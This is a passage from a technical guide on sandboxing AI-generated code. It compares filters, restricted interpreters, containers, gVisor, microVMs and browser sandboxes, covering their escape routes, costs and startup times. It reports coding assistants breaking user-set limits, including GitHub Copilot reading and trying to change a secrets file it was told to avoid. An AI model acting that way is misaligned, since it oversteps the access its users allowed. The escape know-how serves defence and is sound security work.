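Commenters suggested settings, review and version control more often than sandboxing, and all three leave the code running on the host. The 7% figure doesn't mean that they overlooked sandboxing in the other 93% of cases, because a third of the 446 posts concerned only privacy, including complaints that vendors were vague about how they used customers' data. A sandbox would do little about those concerns. The counts also cover only what people recommended in public, and Akhond and colleagues didn't ask whether the commenters followed their own advice.

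Version control is a particularly incomplete substitute for sandboxing. It keeps earlier versions of files, so developers can restore a deleted program, but they cannot use it to retrieve a customer list that a script has sent to someone else.

### Developers who considered isolation and declined it

People who stopped using a sandbox are the most likely to have made an informed decision. Six of the seven former users in Prasakis's survey said that the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Prasakis offered this answer only to former users, so the survey doesn't measure how many current users agree but keep using a sandbox, perhaps because an employer requires it.

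Prasakis asked 33 current and former users what difficulties they had experienced. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent in an analysis tool, which the survey didn't cover.

| Difficulty | People who named it | Nearest equivalent in an analysis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recreating settings, tools and logins from scratch | 8 | Installing the packages that scripts import |
| Getting network connections to work | 8 | Reaching a database or web service |
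| Sharing files between the sandbox and the host | 7 | Passing uploads in and charts out |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 | Keeping customers' sessions separate |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 | Installing it on a laptop and again on the server |
| Slowness | 4 | A longer wait for each answer |
| Crashes | 3 | An answer that never arrives |
| Different operating systems on the host and in the sandbox | 3 | Building the tool on a Mac and deploying it on Linux |
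| Usual tools that don't work inside | 2 | Libraries that rely on other software on the server |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Those who did mostly struggled to make the sandbox resemble the machine they were used to. In written comments, people asked for sandboxes that were "nearly invisible" and for a way to save a working setup as a template. Prasakis later compared how well several sandboxes handled the most common difficulties.

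Only four people in the survey complained about speed. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not apply to analysis tools, because a programmer may start one sandbox in the morning and work in it for hours, while an analysis tool may need to start a new one as a sales manager waits for an answer. The survey also missed anyone who rejected sandboxes as too slow without trying one.

Many people who don't use a sandbox still want what it provides. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 34% of the responses called for firmer limits or better data protection, and 19% called for ways to contain or undo mistakes, including sandboxes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to avoid constantly watching agents by confining them to selected folders and tools, which is much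 of what a sandbox does.

Developers also pass up isolation in ordinary software. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) cite their earlier count of software packages for several operating systems, in which fewer than 1% directly used the system's sandboxing functions. Some of the rest may not need these functions, because an administrator can restrict a program from outside without changing its code, and many packages are too simple to need a sandbox. Alhindi and Hallett also cite interviews with 13 expert Linux users, which suggest that people may abandon an application if its developers remove features to make it safer. Developers who expect this have a reason not to add a sandbox.

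To see why these functions are so little used, Alhindi and Hallett watched seven developers try one of them, Seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program can make. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. All seven had used Seccomp before, and each had an hour to sandbox a 115-line program that checked whether a remote server was reachable and kept a log.

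Six of the seven developers produced a working sandbox, and no two were the same. All six sandboxes allowed only the system calls on a list, but the lists had between nine and 27 entries, and the developers added between 19 and 298 lines of code. They ran the program between eight and 30 times before they were satisfied. The seventh developer spent most of the hour trying to understand an example they had copied and did not finish.

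Participants also turned down stricter protection when it would have made the program harder to maintain. Seccomp can check the details of a system call, such as what kind of network connection a program is trying to open, but only one of the six participants used it to do this. Another decided against it because the filter would need changing if the server moved to a newer type of internet address. Even the participant with the strictest filter did not want to rearrange a whole program to suit Seccomp.

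The trial had seven participants, too few to estimate how common these choices are, and writing a Seccomp filter is much harder than switching on a ready-made sandbox. Developers who use a container don't usually have to list system calls, but they still have to decide which files, packages and network addresses the code needs. The trial suggests that competent people will decide differently even for a very small program.

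### Developers who wrongly believe they are protected

Two of the six working sandboxes in the Seccomp trial allowed far more than the program needed. Both developers had recorded the system calls the program made and then permitted all of them, including those it used only at startup. Their lists contained 15 unnecessary entries. One of these allowed the program to start other programs, so an attacker who took control of the program could have run their own software. Alhindi and Hallett judged these sandboxes somewhat ineffective.

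One of the two gave the recorded list to ChatGPT and asked it to write the filter. The first version allowed everything by default, which the participant noticed and corrected. The program then failed when it tried to rename its log file, and the participant fixed that after a hint from the researchers. But they trusted the rest of the filter, which still allowed the program to start other programs. They had chosen ChatGPT to save time but took longer than anyone else who finished. The other developer wrote a filter by hand that was also too permissive, so the main mistake was trusting the recorded list, and using ChatGPT did not correct it.

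Developers usually notice when a sandbox is too strict, because the program stops with an error, but a sandbox that is too loose causes no errors, and they may take the smooth run as a sign of success. For example, an analysis tool would still run without errors if its sandbox left the company's internal network open.

Developers can expose part of the problem by trying an action that their filter should block. One participant in the trial did this, and the action succeeded because they had forgotten to switch the filter on. However, this only tests the action that the developer tries. One of the developers with an over-permissive list also ran such a test, and the list stayed too broad.

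People who rely on a tool's built-in protection may be mistaken about whether it exists or is running. Seven of Prasakis's respondents considered built-in sandboxing sufficient, which may have been true for some of them. But 59 of the 68 coding-agent users in the survey used Claude Code, whose sandbox is optional, and Prasakis didn't ask whether they had turned it on.

Even someone who has turned on the sandbox needs to know what it covers. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists separate settings for enabling the sandbox, restricting files, hiding credentials and limiting network access. By default, enabling the sandbox also lets commands inside it skip the usual permission checks. This saves the user from repeated questions but makes any gap in the other settings more serious.

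Barbaste and colleagues found that in the source code of OpenCode, one of the coding agents without a sandbox of its own, the word "sandbox" refers to git worktrees. A git worktree is an additional working copy of a project, which lets an agent make changes without disturbing the main copy. It doesn't stop a command from reading a password stored elsewhere on the computer, but a developer who saw the word in the code could easily conclude that OpenCode isolates the commands it runs.

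Some users report that tools ignore the limits they set. Of the 297 posts about security that Akhond and colleagues analysed, 16.5% described an editor breaking a rule that the user had set, for instance by changing files on a list it was supposed to leave alone. Most of these reports are unconfirmed, but the researchers reproduced one case about privacy. They configured GitHub Copilot to stay out of a file containing secrets, but after two further requests for help with a database problem, it read the file and tried to change it. Users may reasonably take such an instruction or setting for an isolation boundary, but it is not one if the tool can ignore it.

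People's confidence in their own understanding is also a poor guide to how much they understand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood how agents behave. In the team's earlier interviews, almost half of the participants said they understood this only partly or not at all. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly, since the interviewees spoke freely and the survey respondents chose from a list. Still, 63% of the survey respondents doubted that agents always did what they claimed, which is hard to reconcile with full understanding.

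Mistakenly believing that a sandbox is in place does additional harm because it makes people less careful. Three of the interviewees paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment, and 82% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permissions there. This is sensible if the sandbox works, but if the application has fallen back to a weaker mode without the user noticing, as CrewAI's tool could, the user has lost the isolation and is also less careful about permissions.

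The boundary may also work as configured but allow more access than the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but the agent changed other projects too. A developer of an analysis tool could make the same mistake by giving a sandbox access to a folder of every customer's uploads when the script needs only `sales.csv`.

Researchers could check developers' beliefs against their actual settings. UpGuard, a security company, analysed the permissions in 18,470 Claude configuration files from public GitHub repositories. This method doesn't rely on people's memories, but developers normally keep such files private, so those who published them may be less careful than average. Researchers also cannot tell from the files whether a developer who granted broad permissions was running the agent inside a container, where those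 permissions would do less harm.

### What carries over to analysis tools

There appears to be no controlled study, survey or set of interviews on how developers of analysis tools think about sandboxes. The three data or AI specialists in Prasakis's survey answered questions about coding agents, and Prasakis didn't report their answers separately. The percentages from coding-agent users therefore can't be used as estimates for people who build analysis tools.

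Some of the reasons probably carry over, including the difficulty of giving a sandbox the files, packages and network connections it needs. Other difficulties will matter less. For example, a script that adds up sales figures doesn't need the programmer's personal settings and logins, so a developer can prepare one standard environment and use it for every customer.

The number of analysis-tool developers who have never considered isolation is harder to predict, because awareness may depend heavily on which component they choose. Anyone who writes the line that passes a model's script to a Python interpreter knows that generated code will run, but someone who adds a ready-made component may see only a function that takes a question and a table and returns an answer. LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` option forces that developer to notice that code will run, while PandasAI's optional sandbox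 is easy to miss.

False confidence could be more common among developers of hosted analysis tools than among coding-agent users, who can watch the agent work on their own machines. The developer of a hosted tool usually isn't present when a customer's script runs.

Researchers could test developers' awareness by asking them to build the same small sales tool with one of two randomly assigned versions of a framework, identical except that one runs generated code in a sandbox by default. They would then record where each tool ran its code, and ask the developers where they thought it ran and why. Comparing the answers with the records would distinguish developers who had never thought about isolation, those who had rejected it, and those who wrongly believed they had it.

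## Choosing the isolation boundary

Isolation boundaries for generated code range from a list of forbidden words to a separate virtual machine for every customer. Choosing one is easier once the developer has listed what the code needs to do its job and what it could harm if it went wrong.

### What the code needs and what it could harm

The first list covers the programming language, packages, size of the data, network access and state. The second covers other people's data, credentials, internal services and computing capacity. *Sandboxing*, a page in the documentation for the workflow software Flyte, gives examples of harm to compare with the second list, including a wiped table, stolen keys, an endless loop and a script that starts thousands of threads. Developers can easily forget the last two because they exhaust the machine's resources without touching any data.

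Here are both lists for two typical cases. In the first, an analyst working alone on a company laptop uses a notebook, a document that runs code in small steps and shows each result underneath. In the second, a company offers the sales-analysis tool online to many customers.

| | Single-user notebook | Shared service |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs** | | |
| Language | Python | Python |
| Packages | pandas and whatever else the analyst has installed | pandas, a chart library and a fixed set of others |
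| Data size | Files of up to several gigabytes, already on the laptop | Uploads of up to 100 megabytes |
| Network | A company database, occasionally | None while the script runs |
| State | Variables kept all afternoon | Variables kept for one conversation |
| **Could harm** | | |
| Other people's data | Whatever colleagues' files the laptop holds | Every other customer's uploads |
| Credentials | Saved passwords, the database login | The service's database password and model key |
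| Internal services | Anything the laptop can contact on the company network | The provider's other servers |
| Computing capacity | A frozen laptop | Slow or failed answers for every customer |

What the code needs determines which boundaries will work, and the harm it could do determines how strong the boundary should be. But a boundary protects only what is outside it. gVisor's *Performance Guide* notes that a sandbox does little for a trusted database, because the valuable data is already inside with the program. Likewise, a microVM can't protect a database password that the developer has put inside it. Before comparing boundaries, the developer should therefore make sure credentials stay outside the sandbox.

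### Text filters

A text filter, such as PandasAI's inspection of scripts, is not an isolation boundary, because an attacker only needs code that the filter fails to recognise. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* warns that attackers can usually bypass such filters.

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeShield, Meta's scanner for insecure generated code, on 470 unsafe scripts and 164 harmless ones. CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe scripts and allowed 93% of the harmless ones. Almost a third of the unsafe scripts would therefore have run with all the application's permissions, while some users would have seen errors when running harmless code.

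A filter is still useful as an early check. It runs quickly, catches ordinary mistakes, and can identify what the model should correct before the application starts a sandbox. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the application checks the script's structure, runs the script in a container, and then checks the output before accepting it. Because the container limits the harm from scripts the filter misses, the developer can also make the filter more lenient so that it refuses fewer harmless scripts.

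### Restricted interpreters

A restricted interpreter, like the one in smolagents, controls a script as it runs. STELP, which Shinde and colleagues built at the bank Capital One, is a recent example for Python. It converts the script into a tree of operations and rejects it if the tree contains anything outside a permitted list. It then works through the tree one operation at a time. It also applies time limits and sends any call to an outside tool through a separate program.

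The team tested STELP on the same 634 scripts. The harmless ones came from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. A language model created the unsafe ones by inserting 12 kinds of weakness into those exercises, such as endless loops and unsafe file access, and people then removed faulty examples. STELP blocked all 470 unsafe scripts and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones.

These results probably overstate how well STELP would do in an analysis tool. The team wrote STELP's settings by hand to permit the minimum that the harmless scripts needed, adjusted them slightly, then measured the results on the same scripts. Most of the unsafe scripts failed because they imported or called something outside that minimum. An analysis tool has to permit pandas, which can open files and web addresses. The test doesn't show whether STELP would stop an attacker who used only permitted libraries.

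STELP adds little delay to most scripts. In a test of 262 scripts, each run 30 times with and without STELP on a machine with ten processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, the median delay was 0.19 milliseconds and the longest was 520 milliseconds. Among common Python statements, loops slowed down the most. The interpreter handles a pandas calculation over a million rows as a single call, so the calculation should take little extra time, but a plain Python loop over the same rows could become much slower.

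When STELP blocks a script, a second language model generates feedback on the problem for the model that wrote it. In the STELP team's test, 90.2% of the samples needed fewer than two retries to repair, while about 8% needed more than ten. Each retry requires another response from the model, so a user would wait far longer for the rewrite than for STELP's checks.

STELP still relies on the standard Python interpreter. An attacker who finds a gap in the permitted list, or a permitted function that does too much, gets the permissions of the interpreter's process. Shinde and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection and present STELP as compatible with other sandboxes.

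Monty, from the software company Pydantic, replaces the standard Python interpreter with one written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. According to the podcast Talk Python, code in Monty cannot reach files, environment variables or the network unless the application allows it. To escape these limits, an attacker would need a flaw in Monty or in a function that the application had given it. The podcast's notes list startup times of about six microseconds for Monty, over a second for containers and nearly three seconds for Pyodide, but they don't describe the test. *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes putting Monty inside a second sandbox for extra protection.

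Monty runs only part of the Python language, and Pydantic publishes a list of the differences. According to Flyte's documentation, its Monty sandbox has no imports, files or network, so the sales script would fail at its first line, `import pandas`. The developer would have to write functions such as `revenue_by_region` in advance, and the model would write short programs that call them. This works well when customers ask predictable questions, but otherwise the developer will have to keep writing new functions.

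### Operating-system rules on a process

The operating system can also restrict an ordinary process. The script runs in the standard Python interpreter with the packages already on the machine, but the kernel blocks it from opening files or making connections that the rules don't allow.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for Linux machines on which AI agents run code. It combines Seccomp with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own later access to files and network ports. The kernel enforces every rule that can be set in advance, such as "read this folder and nothing else". A separate supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what the script does as it runs, such as which server it tries to contact. The user needs neither administrator rights nor a container image, the package of files from which a container starts.

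Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, running Linux 6.18:

- **Startup:** A trivial command took about 5 milliseconds longer under Sandlock (median of 20 runs). Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command.
- **Running speed:** Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled as many requests per second under Sandlock as without it, apart from normal variation. In Docker it reached about 76% of that speed. Each result was the median of five runs of 100,000 requests.
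- **Network messages:** When the supervisor had to check each message, the time for a small message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds.

The last increase is too small for a user to notice when the script contacts a database or web service a few times. Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock, and the two authors call their evaluation preliminary. In that evaluation, Sandlock also passed all ten simple checks of whether it blocked and allowed the right actions. These checks show that the rules work, but they didn't test Sandlock against a skilled attacker.

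Python, its compiled extensions and several common programming tools ran unmodified in Sandlock once they had access to temporary folders. The developer's main job is to list the files and addresses that a script may use. If the list omits a folder that a package needs, the package fails. Sandlock won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12, which avoids the kind of silent fallback that weakened CrewAI's tool.

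To escape, an attacker would have to compromise the supervisor or the host's kernel, which still handles the script's permitted system calls. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock addresses. They also warn that its memory limits contain buggy programs better than hostile ones, and recommend a microVM when untrusted customers share a machine.

Other operating systems have different mechanisms. The Mac's is called Seatbelt, and Prasakis argues it is hard to rank against a microVM. Seatbelt enforces its rules inside the kernel, but the restricted program still shares that kernel with the rest of the computer.

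### Containers

The developer can limit a container's memory and processor time and run it without network access. The container provides an ordinary Linux environment, so nearly all Linux software works, including pandas and packages with compiled parts.

Because a container shares the host's kernel, an attacker can escape through a flaw in that kernel, in the software that sets up the container, or in the container's settings. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one Linux server and counted the published flaws in the software beneath them. In the two years to May 2026, runc, the program that Docker uses to start containers, had four flaws that could let code escape. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws of all kinds. Code in a container can exploit only some of those, but they include any that an ordinary program can trigger.

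Settings can make a container much weaker. Daytona, one of the five products, starts its containers in Docker's "privileged" mode, which turns off several of Docker's usual protections. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that an operator could not add five of seven additional Linux safeguards to Daytona without changing its source code. They also ran 28 checks for host information visible from inside the sandbox. Daytona's container exposed ten details, including the serial numbers of the server's disks, while gVisor exposed two and the three microVM products exposed one between them.

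Creating a container takes 200 to 500 milliseconds from a cold start, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, or about 50 milliseconds if the application keeps containers ready. With the other checks in the paper's design, the total delay from a cold start is 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. The paper describes this delay as acceptable for interactive use because the model takes a similar time to write the code. It doesn't specify the machine or container image used for these figures. Startup takes seconds when the service also has to build the image, according to Flyte's documentation.

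The developer has to write and update the image, choose limits, and decide which folders the script can see. The script should not have administrator rights or access to Docker's controls, because either could let it escape the container. If the service later needs a stronger boundary, the developer can often reuse the same image with gVisor or a microVM.

### gVisor

gVisor places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. When the sales script opens `sales.csv`, the Sentry receives the system call and answers it with its own code. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a system call straight through. It may need the host's help to read the file, but it makes its own request, so the script cannot choose the exact instructions that reach the host's kernel.

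Linux also restricts the Sentry. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter on the Sentry allowed 84 system calls, whereas Docker's standard filter allows 361. To escape, an attacker would have to take control of the Sentry and then break through the restrictions around it. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* therefore doesn't count a flaw in the Sentry alone as an escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three published flaws in gVisor in the two years they studied. Two could leak information about the host, and none allowed an escape.

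gVisor doesn't protect against everything. It offers little defence against side channels, in which a program infers secrets from the behaviour of the hardware, such as small differences in timing. It relies on the host's usual limits to stop a script from using up memory or processor time, and the developer still has to restrict the network.

Because the Sentry reimplements the kernel's interface, some software behaves differently or fails. Engineers who tested gVisor on tens of thousands of software-development tasks describe possible causes on the gVisor blog, including missing system files, file-system differences, and timing errors that slower system calls make more likely. A script that reads a table and draws a chart is less likely to fail than a software build because the features it uses are more common. The developer should still test every package the tool offers under gVisor before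 switching to it.

The effect on speed depends on what the script does. Calculations run directly on the processor, so they lose almost no speed, while system calls, file operations and network connections take longer. According to the *Performance Guide*, slowdown should be minimal for data processing. gVisor's *Production guide* gives the same forecast for data pipelines but warns of worse performance for databases. Ant, a Chinese payments company, tuned gVisor for its own systems and reported that 70% of its applications running on it slowed by less than 1%, and another 25% by less than 3% (gVisor, 2021).

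*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine AI agents in use at a health-technology company whose subsidiaries serve hospitals. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20% to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the delay for each new connection was at most 1% of the response time. Maiti doesn't explain how the company made these measurements.

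The slower file reads didn't matter to those agents, which spent most of their time waiting for the model. Slower reads could matter more to an analysis tool. If a script spends one second reading a large file from disk, a 40% slowdown would add 0.4 seconds. But gVisor shouldn't slow the work pandas does to turn a CSV file's text into numbers, so the whole script would slow by less than 40%.

A team that already uses containers can switch to gVisor with relatively few changes. It installs gVisor on its servers, selects it in place of runc, and tests its existing images. gVisor can also run without special support for virtual machines, which helps companies whose servers are rented virtual machines. Pigment chose gVisor for the agents in its planning software.

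### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. A program called a virtual machine monitor provides a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. An attacker who takes over the microVM's kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to escape must also break the monitor or the part of the host that supports it. Prasakis notes that Amazon uses Firecracker, its own microVM software, for its Lambda and Fargate services, and that E2B and Vercel Sandbox run AI agents in microVMs.

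Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of the host's kernel each product used while running the same small Python program, which loaded pandas and NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. They counted the different kinds of system call that reached the host:

| Product | Type of boundary | Kinds of system call |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 |
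| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 |
| gVisor | Separate kernel in software | 41 |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 62 |

Using fewer system calls exposes less of the host's kernel to attack, but the parts still exposed can have flaws. Firecracker had two published flaws in the period that could let code affect the host, both from 2026, and Cloud Hypervisor had one. One of the Firecracker flaws was a memory error in a simulated device, and the other let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Nobody had demonstrated a complete host takeover through these two flaws.

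gVisor had no published escapes in the period, but that doesn't show it is safer than Firecracker. Researchers find more flaws in software they examine more closely, and companies may fix some flaws without announcing them. Libkrun had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public programme of automated testing for it, so they left it out of their ranking. They also did not give an overall ranking. They assumed that one organisation was running untrusted code on its own servers, and did not test whether one customer could attack another, which is the main concern for a shared service.

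Most Linux software works in a microVM because the microVM runs a real Linux kernel. The main requirement is a server that supports virtual machines, which some rented servers don't. A microVM doesn't automatically share files with the host, so the application has to copy `sales.csv` in and the chart out. NVIDIA says microVMs require a lot of resources and engineering. A hosted service such as E2B does much of the engineering, but the customer's data then goes to another company.

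The main overhead of running a microVM is memory. An agent's microVM does almost nothing while it waits for the model, yet it still occupies host memory (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026). The system presented in their paper, *Tide*, returns some of this memory during waits and after each tool finishes. In tests of three coding agents on six tasks each, it reduced memory use by 34% to 45% and increased the agents' running time by 1% to 5%.

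*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, runs millions of sandboxes a day to train and test its models. One of the company's servers can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. At those densities, 10,000 simultaneous sessions would need four servers with containers or 13 with microVMs. This is only a rough guide to what an analysis service would need, because DeepSeek uses the two kinds of sandbox for different tasks.

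Startup times are harder to compare. The DeepSeek report describes microVMs as slower to start than containers, but Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 300 for Docker. They don't describe a test for the Firecracker figure. Startup time will depend heavily on image size and on whether the provider keeps sandboxes ready, so a developer should time the service's own image before rejecting either option as too slow.

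### WebAssembly and the user's browser

Developers can run a WebAssembly engine on a server, but an analysis tool can use the one already in the user's browser. In the design NVIDIA describes, the server sends the browser a web page containing Pyodide and the generated script. The browser runs the script and draws the chart.

An attacker could reach the user's files only by breaking the browser's sandbox, which browser makers design to contain hostile websites. The provider's server and other users' sandboxes are not on the user's machine. But a script in the page may still be able to use the user's login to contact the provider, so the developer should run it in a separate frame, served from a different web address, that has no access to the login. The server must also treat anything the page sends back as untrusted.

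The code runs on the user's computer, which saves the provider money but makes the speed less predictable. *Pluot* (2026), a paper about visualisation software, gives the initial download as 6.4 megabytes, with more for each package. It also cites a report from Pyodide's developers that code runs three to five times slower than in standard Python. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes WebAssembly as nearly as fast as ordinary programs, but this is a claim about the format in general, not a measurement of Python. *WgPy* (2025) reports that NumPy in Pyodide can use only one processor thread, so it can't spread a large calculation across several cores.

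A summary that takes 0.1 seconds on similar hardware outside the browser would take up to half a second in Pyodide, which most users would accept. One that takes 20 seconds outside the browser would take more than a minute. The data must also fit in the browser's memory. The browser can read `sales.csv` without an upload if the customer chose it from their own computer, but if the table is in the provider's database, the server has to send it to the browser, including any columns that the script uses but the customer isn't supposed to see.

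Packages are less of a problem than they were in 2023. NVIDIA shows how to install the chart library Plotly from inside the page, and many, though not all, packages with compiled parts now work too. Variables disappear when the customer closes the tab, so the application has to reload the data and repeat the calculations if the conversation continues the next day.

The developer's main job is to move data and results between the server and the page. The page has to send the script's output or error message back for the model to use. An application that only draws a chart can skip this step, so charts are a good first use for a browser sandbox.

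### When the model is the slow part

A question about sales needs at least two responses from the model, one to write the script and one to explain the result. At the speeds Maiti reports, these take one to six seconds in total. gVisor's extra 5 milliseconds on a new connection would be less than 1% of that wait. Even the largest slowdown Shinde and colleagues measured for STELP, about half a second, would be hard to notice in a six-second answer.

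A cold start is more noticeable. A container and its checks take 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, which would add 5% to 13% to six seconds of model time, but 30% to 80% to one second. Keeping one sandbox for a customer's whole conversation avoids repeating the delay for each script. The application can also start the sandbox while the model is still writing the script, to overlap the two waits.

A slow model response hides the delay that an isolation boundary adds, but it also makes a waiting microVM hold memory for longer, when another customer could have used it. The response time doesn't hide the delay when a dashboard reruns a saved script every morning without calling the model, or when the script itself takes minutes. In those cases the developer should compare how fast the script runs inside each boundary on the real data.

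### Comparing the boundaries

| Boundary | What an attacker must break | What may stop working | Startup and running cost | Developer's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Nothing, if the filter misses the code | Harmless scripts that look suspicious | Very small | Updating the rules |
| Restricted interpreter | The interpreter or a function it permits | Most packages in Monty; anything not on the list in STELP | Microseconds to start Monty; usually under a millisecond extra in STELP, but more for loops | Maintaining lists or writing functions |
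| Operating-system rules | The host's kernel or the supervisor | Packages that need unlisted files | About 5 ms to start Sandlock; almost no slowdown | Listing files and addresses |
| Container | The host's kernel, the container software or unsafe settings | Very little | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds from a cold start | Building images and choosing safe settings |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the restrictions around it | Software that needs unusual kernel features | Little for calculations; 20% to 40% on file reads in one company | Installing gVisor and testing packages |
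| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor or the host's support for it | Very little, if the server supports virtual machines | More memory; startup varies | Managing images and file transfers, or paying a hosted service |
| User's browser | The browser's sandbox, to reach the user's device | Large files, some packages, multi-core calculations | A download of 6.4 MB or more; three to five times slower | Moving data and results between server and page |

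A developer can use the two lists to choose among them:

1. Remove everything the script doesn't need from the sandbox, starting with credentials.
2. Look at what an escape would expose. If it would expose other people's data, or systems that hold it, use gVisor or a microVM, with a separate sandbox for each customer's session. The user's browser is an alternative if the data and packages fit.
3. If an escape would expose only the user's own files, a container or operating-system rules are usually enough.
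4. If something on the needs list doesn't work, supply it from outside the sandbox or try another boundary of similar strength. Don't choose a weaker boundary to make one package run.

The second step is to choose a stronger boundary when other people are at risk, since they had no say in the decision. A contract or regulation may also require one. A text filter or restricted interpreter can run inside any of these boundaries as an extra check, but neither should be the only protection for code that can use pandas freely.

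For the single-user notebook, the analyst should first move the current project into a separate folder, away from saved passwords and other files. If those other files are all personal, the third step applies. On a recent Linux laptop, operating-system rules are the lighter option because the script can use the packages already installed and large files stay where they are. On a Mac or Windows laptop, the analyst can use a container that sees only the project folder. With either option, the analyst keeps one sandbox open all afternoon, so startup time hardly matters. The notebook can also fetch data from the company database outside the sandbox and save it in the project folder.

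The answer changes if the laptop also holds patient records or a colleague's payroll files. An escape would then expose other people's data, so the second step applies and the analyst should use a microVM. SideKernel, the sandbox Prasakis built for coding agents, shows that this is possible on a Mac.

A container on the host's kernel is too weak for the shared service because one kernel flaw could expose every customer's uploads. The company should choose between gVisor and a microVM by running its own packages and largest permitted upload in both. gVisor is the easier change if the service already uses containers, if its servers don't support virtual machines, or if memory is limited. A microVM is the better choice if an important package fails in gVisor or if scripts spend much of their time reading files.

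## Cutting the waiting time

A new gVisor container or microVM goes through several steps before it can run the sales script. Starting the sandbox is often one of the shorter steps, so a service can remove most of the wait without weakening isolation.

### Where the time goes

When a question arrives and no sandbox is ready, the service has to:

1. find a server with enough free memory and processor time
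2. copy the image to that server, if it isn't there already, and unpack it
3. start the sandbox and the Python interpreter inside it
4. import the packages the script uses
5. run the script.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox system of the same name for AI agents and reports how long the middle steps took. The researchers started a container from an image that held pandas, the machine-learning library PyTorch and the language-processing library NLTK. The server had to download the whole image over a one-gigabit-per-second link, and the sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 of those seconds, and starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1.

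Keeping the image on the server avoids the download, but the script still has to import its packages. The team tested this with a large image from Kaggle, a data-science website, with many common packages already installed. Importing just one of the three packages from disk took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds. More than half of that time was spent compiling the package's source code into bytecode, the form that the Python interpreter runs. Compiling the source code in advance reduced the import time to between 1.00 and 2.80 seconds. Developers can do this when they build the image, so it is one of the easiest improvements to make. Restoring a snapshot saved after the import was faster still, at 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

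Some of these single imports took longer than the 2.1 seconds that all three packages took together in the first test. The server in that test had just unpacked the files and probably still had them in memory.

Delays also depend on how busy the service is. In *SpecBox*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) measured cold starts for 32 sandboxes that agents use for tasks such as web browsing and data analysis. Most took two to four seconds, and the heaviest took almost 20. They then ran many agent sessions, most of which used several sandboxes, on one 16-core server. At light load, a session spent less than four seconds in total waiting for sandboxes to start. At the heaviest load, the average total wait per session rose above 50 seconds because the sandboxes competed for the network and other resources. A developer who times a single sandbox on an idle server will therefore underestimate the wait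 at busy times.

### Snapshots

A snapshot of a sandbox's memory can include a running Python interpreter that has already imported its packages, so a sandbox started from the snapshot skips most of the third and fourth steps. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this in Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code written by users or AI. According to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, the service builds the developer's image, starts the application and saves its memory and disk. Each user or session then gets a separate microVM that resumes from the saved state.

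Other snapshots save only the disk, so the sandbox doesn't have to reinstall packages but still has to import them. Cloudflare reports that starting a sandbox, copying in a software project and installing its packages takes 30 seconds, while restoring a backup takes two.

Restoring a snapshot can still be slow. At Vercel, a quarter of disk restores initially took more than 40 seconds. After the company did more of the work in parallel and kept copies of snapshots close to the servers that needed them, three quarters of restores finished in under a second.

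In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how long two microVM products took to restore a snapshot that included memory. E2B took 425 milliseconds and CubeSandbox took 644. More than half of this time passed after the virtual machine had resumed, while the software inside was getting ready to respond.

The team's own system, DeltaBox, returned an agent to an earlier state of its sandbox in an average of 1.86 milliseconds by copying only what had changed since the last save. This isn't comparable to a cold start, because the sandbox was already running. An analysis tool could use the method to undo a script that failed after changing half the columns in a customer's table.

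### How Readie chooses its snapshots

A service could put every package into one large image. That would avoid downloads, but each script would still import its packages from disk. A single large snapshot would avoid the imports, but every script would wait for the service to restore packages it didn't use.

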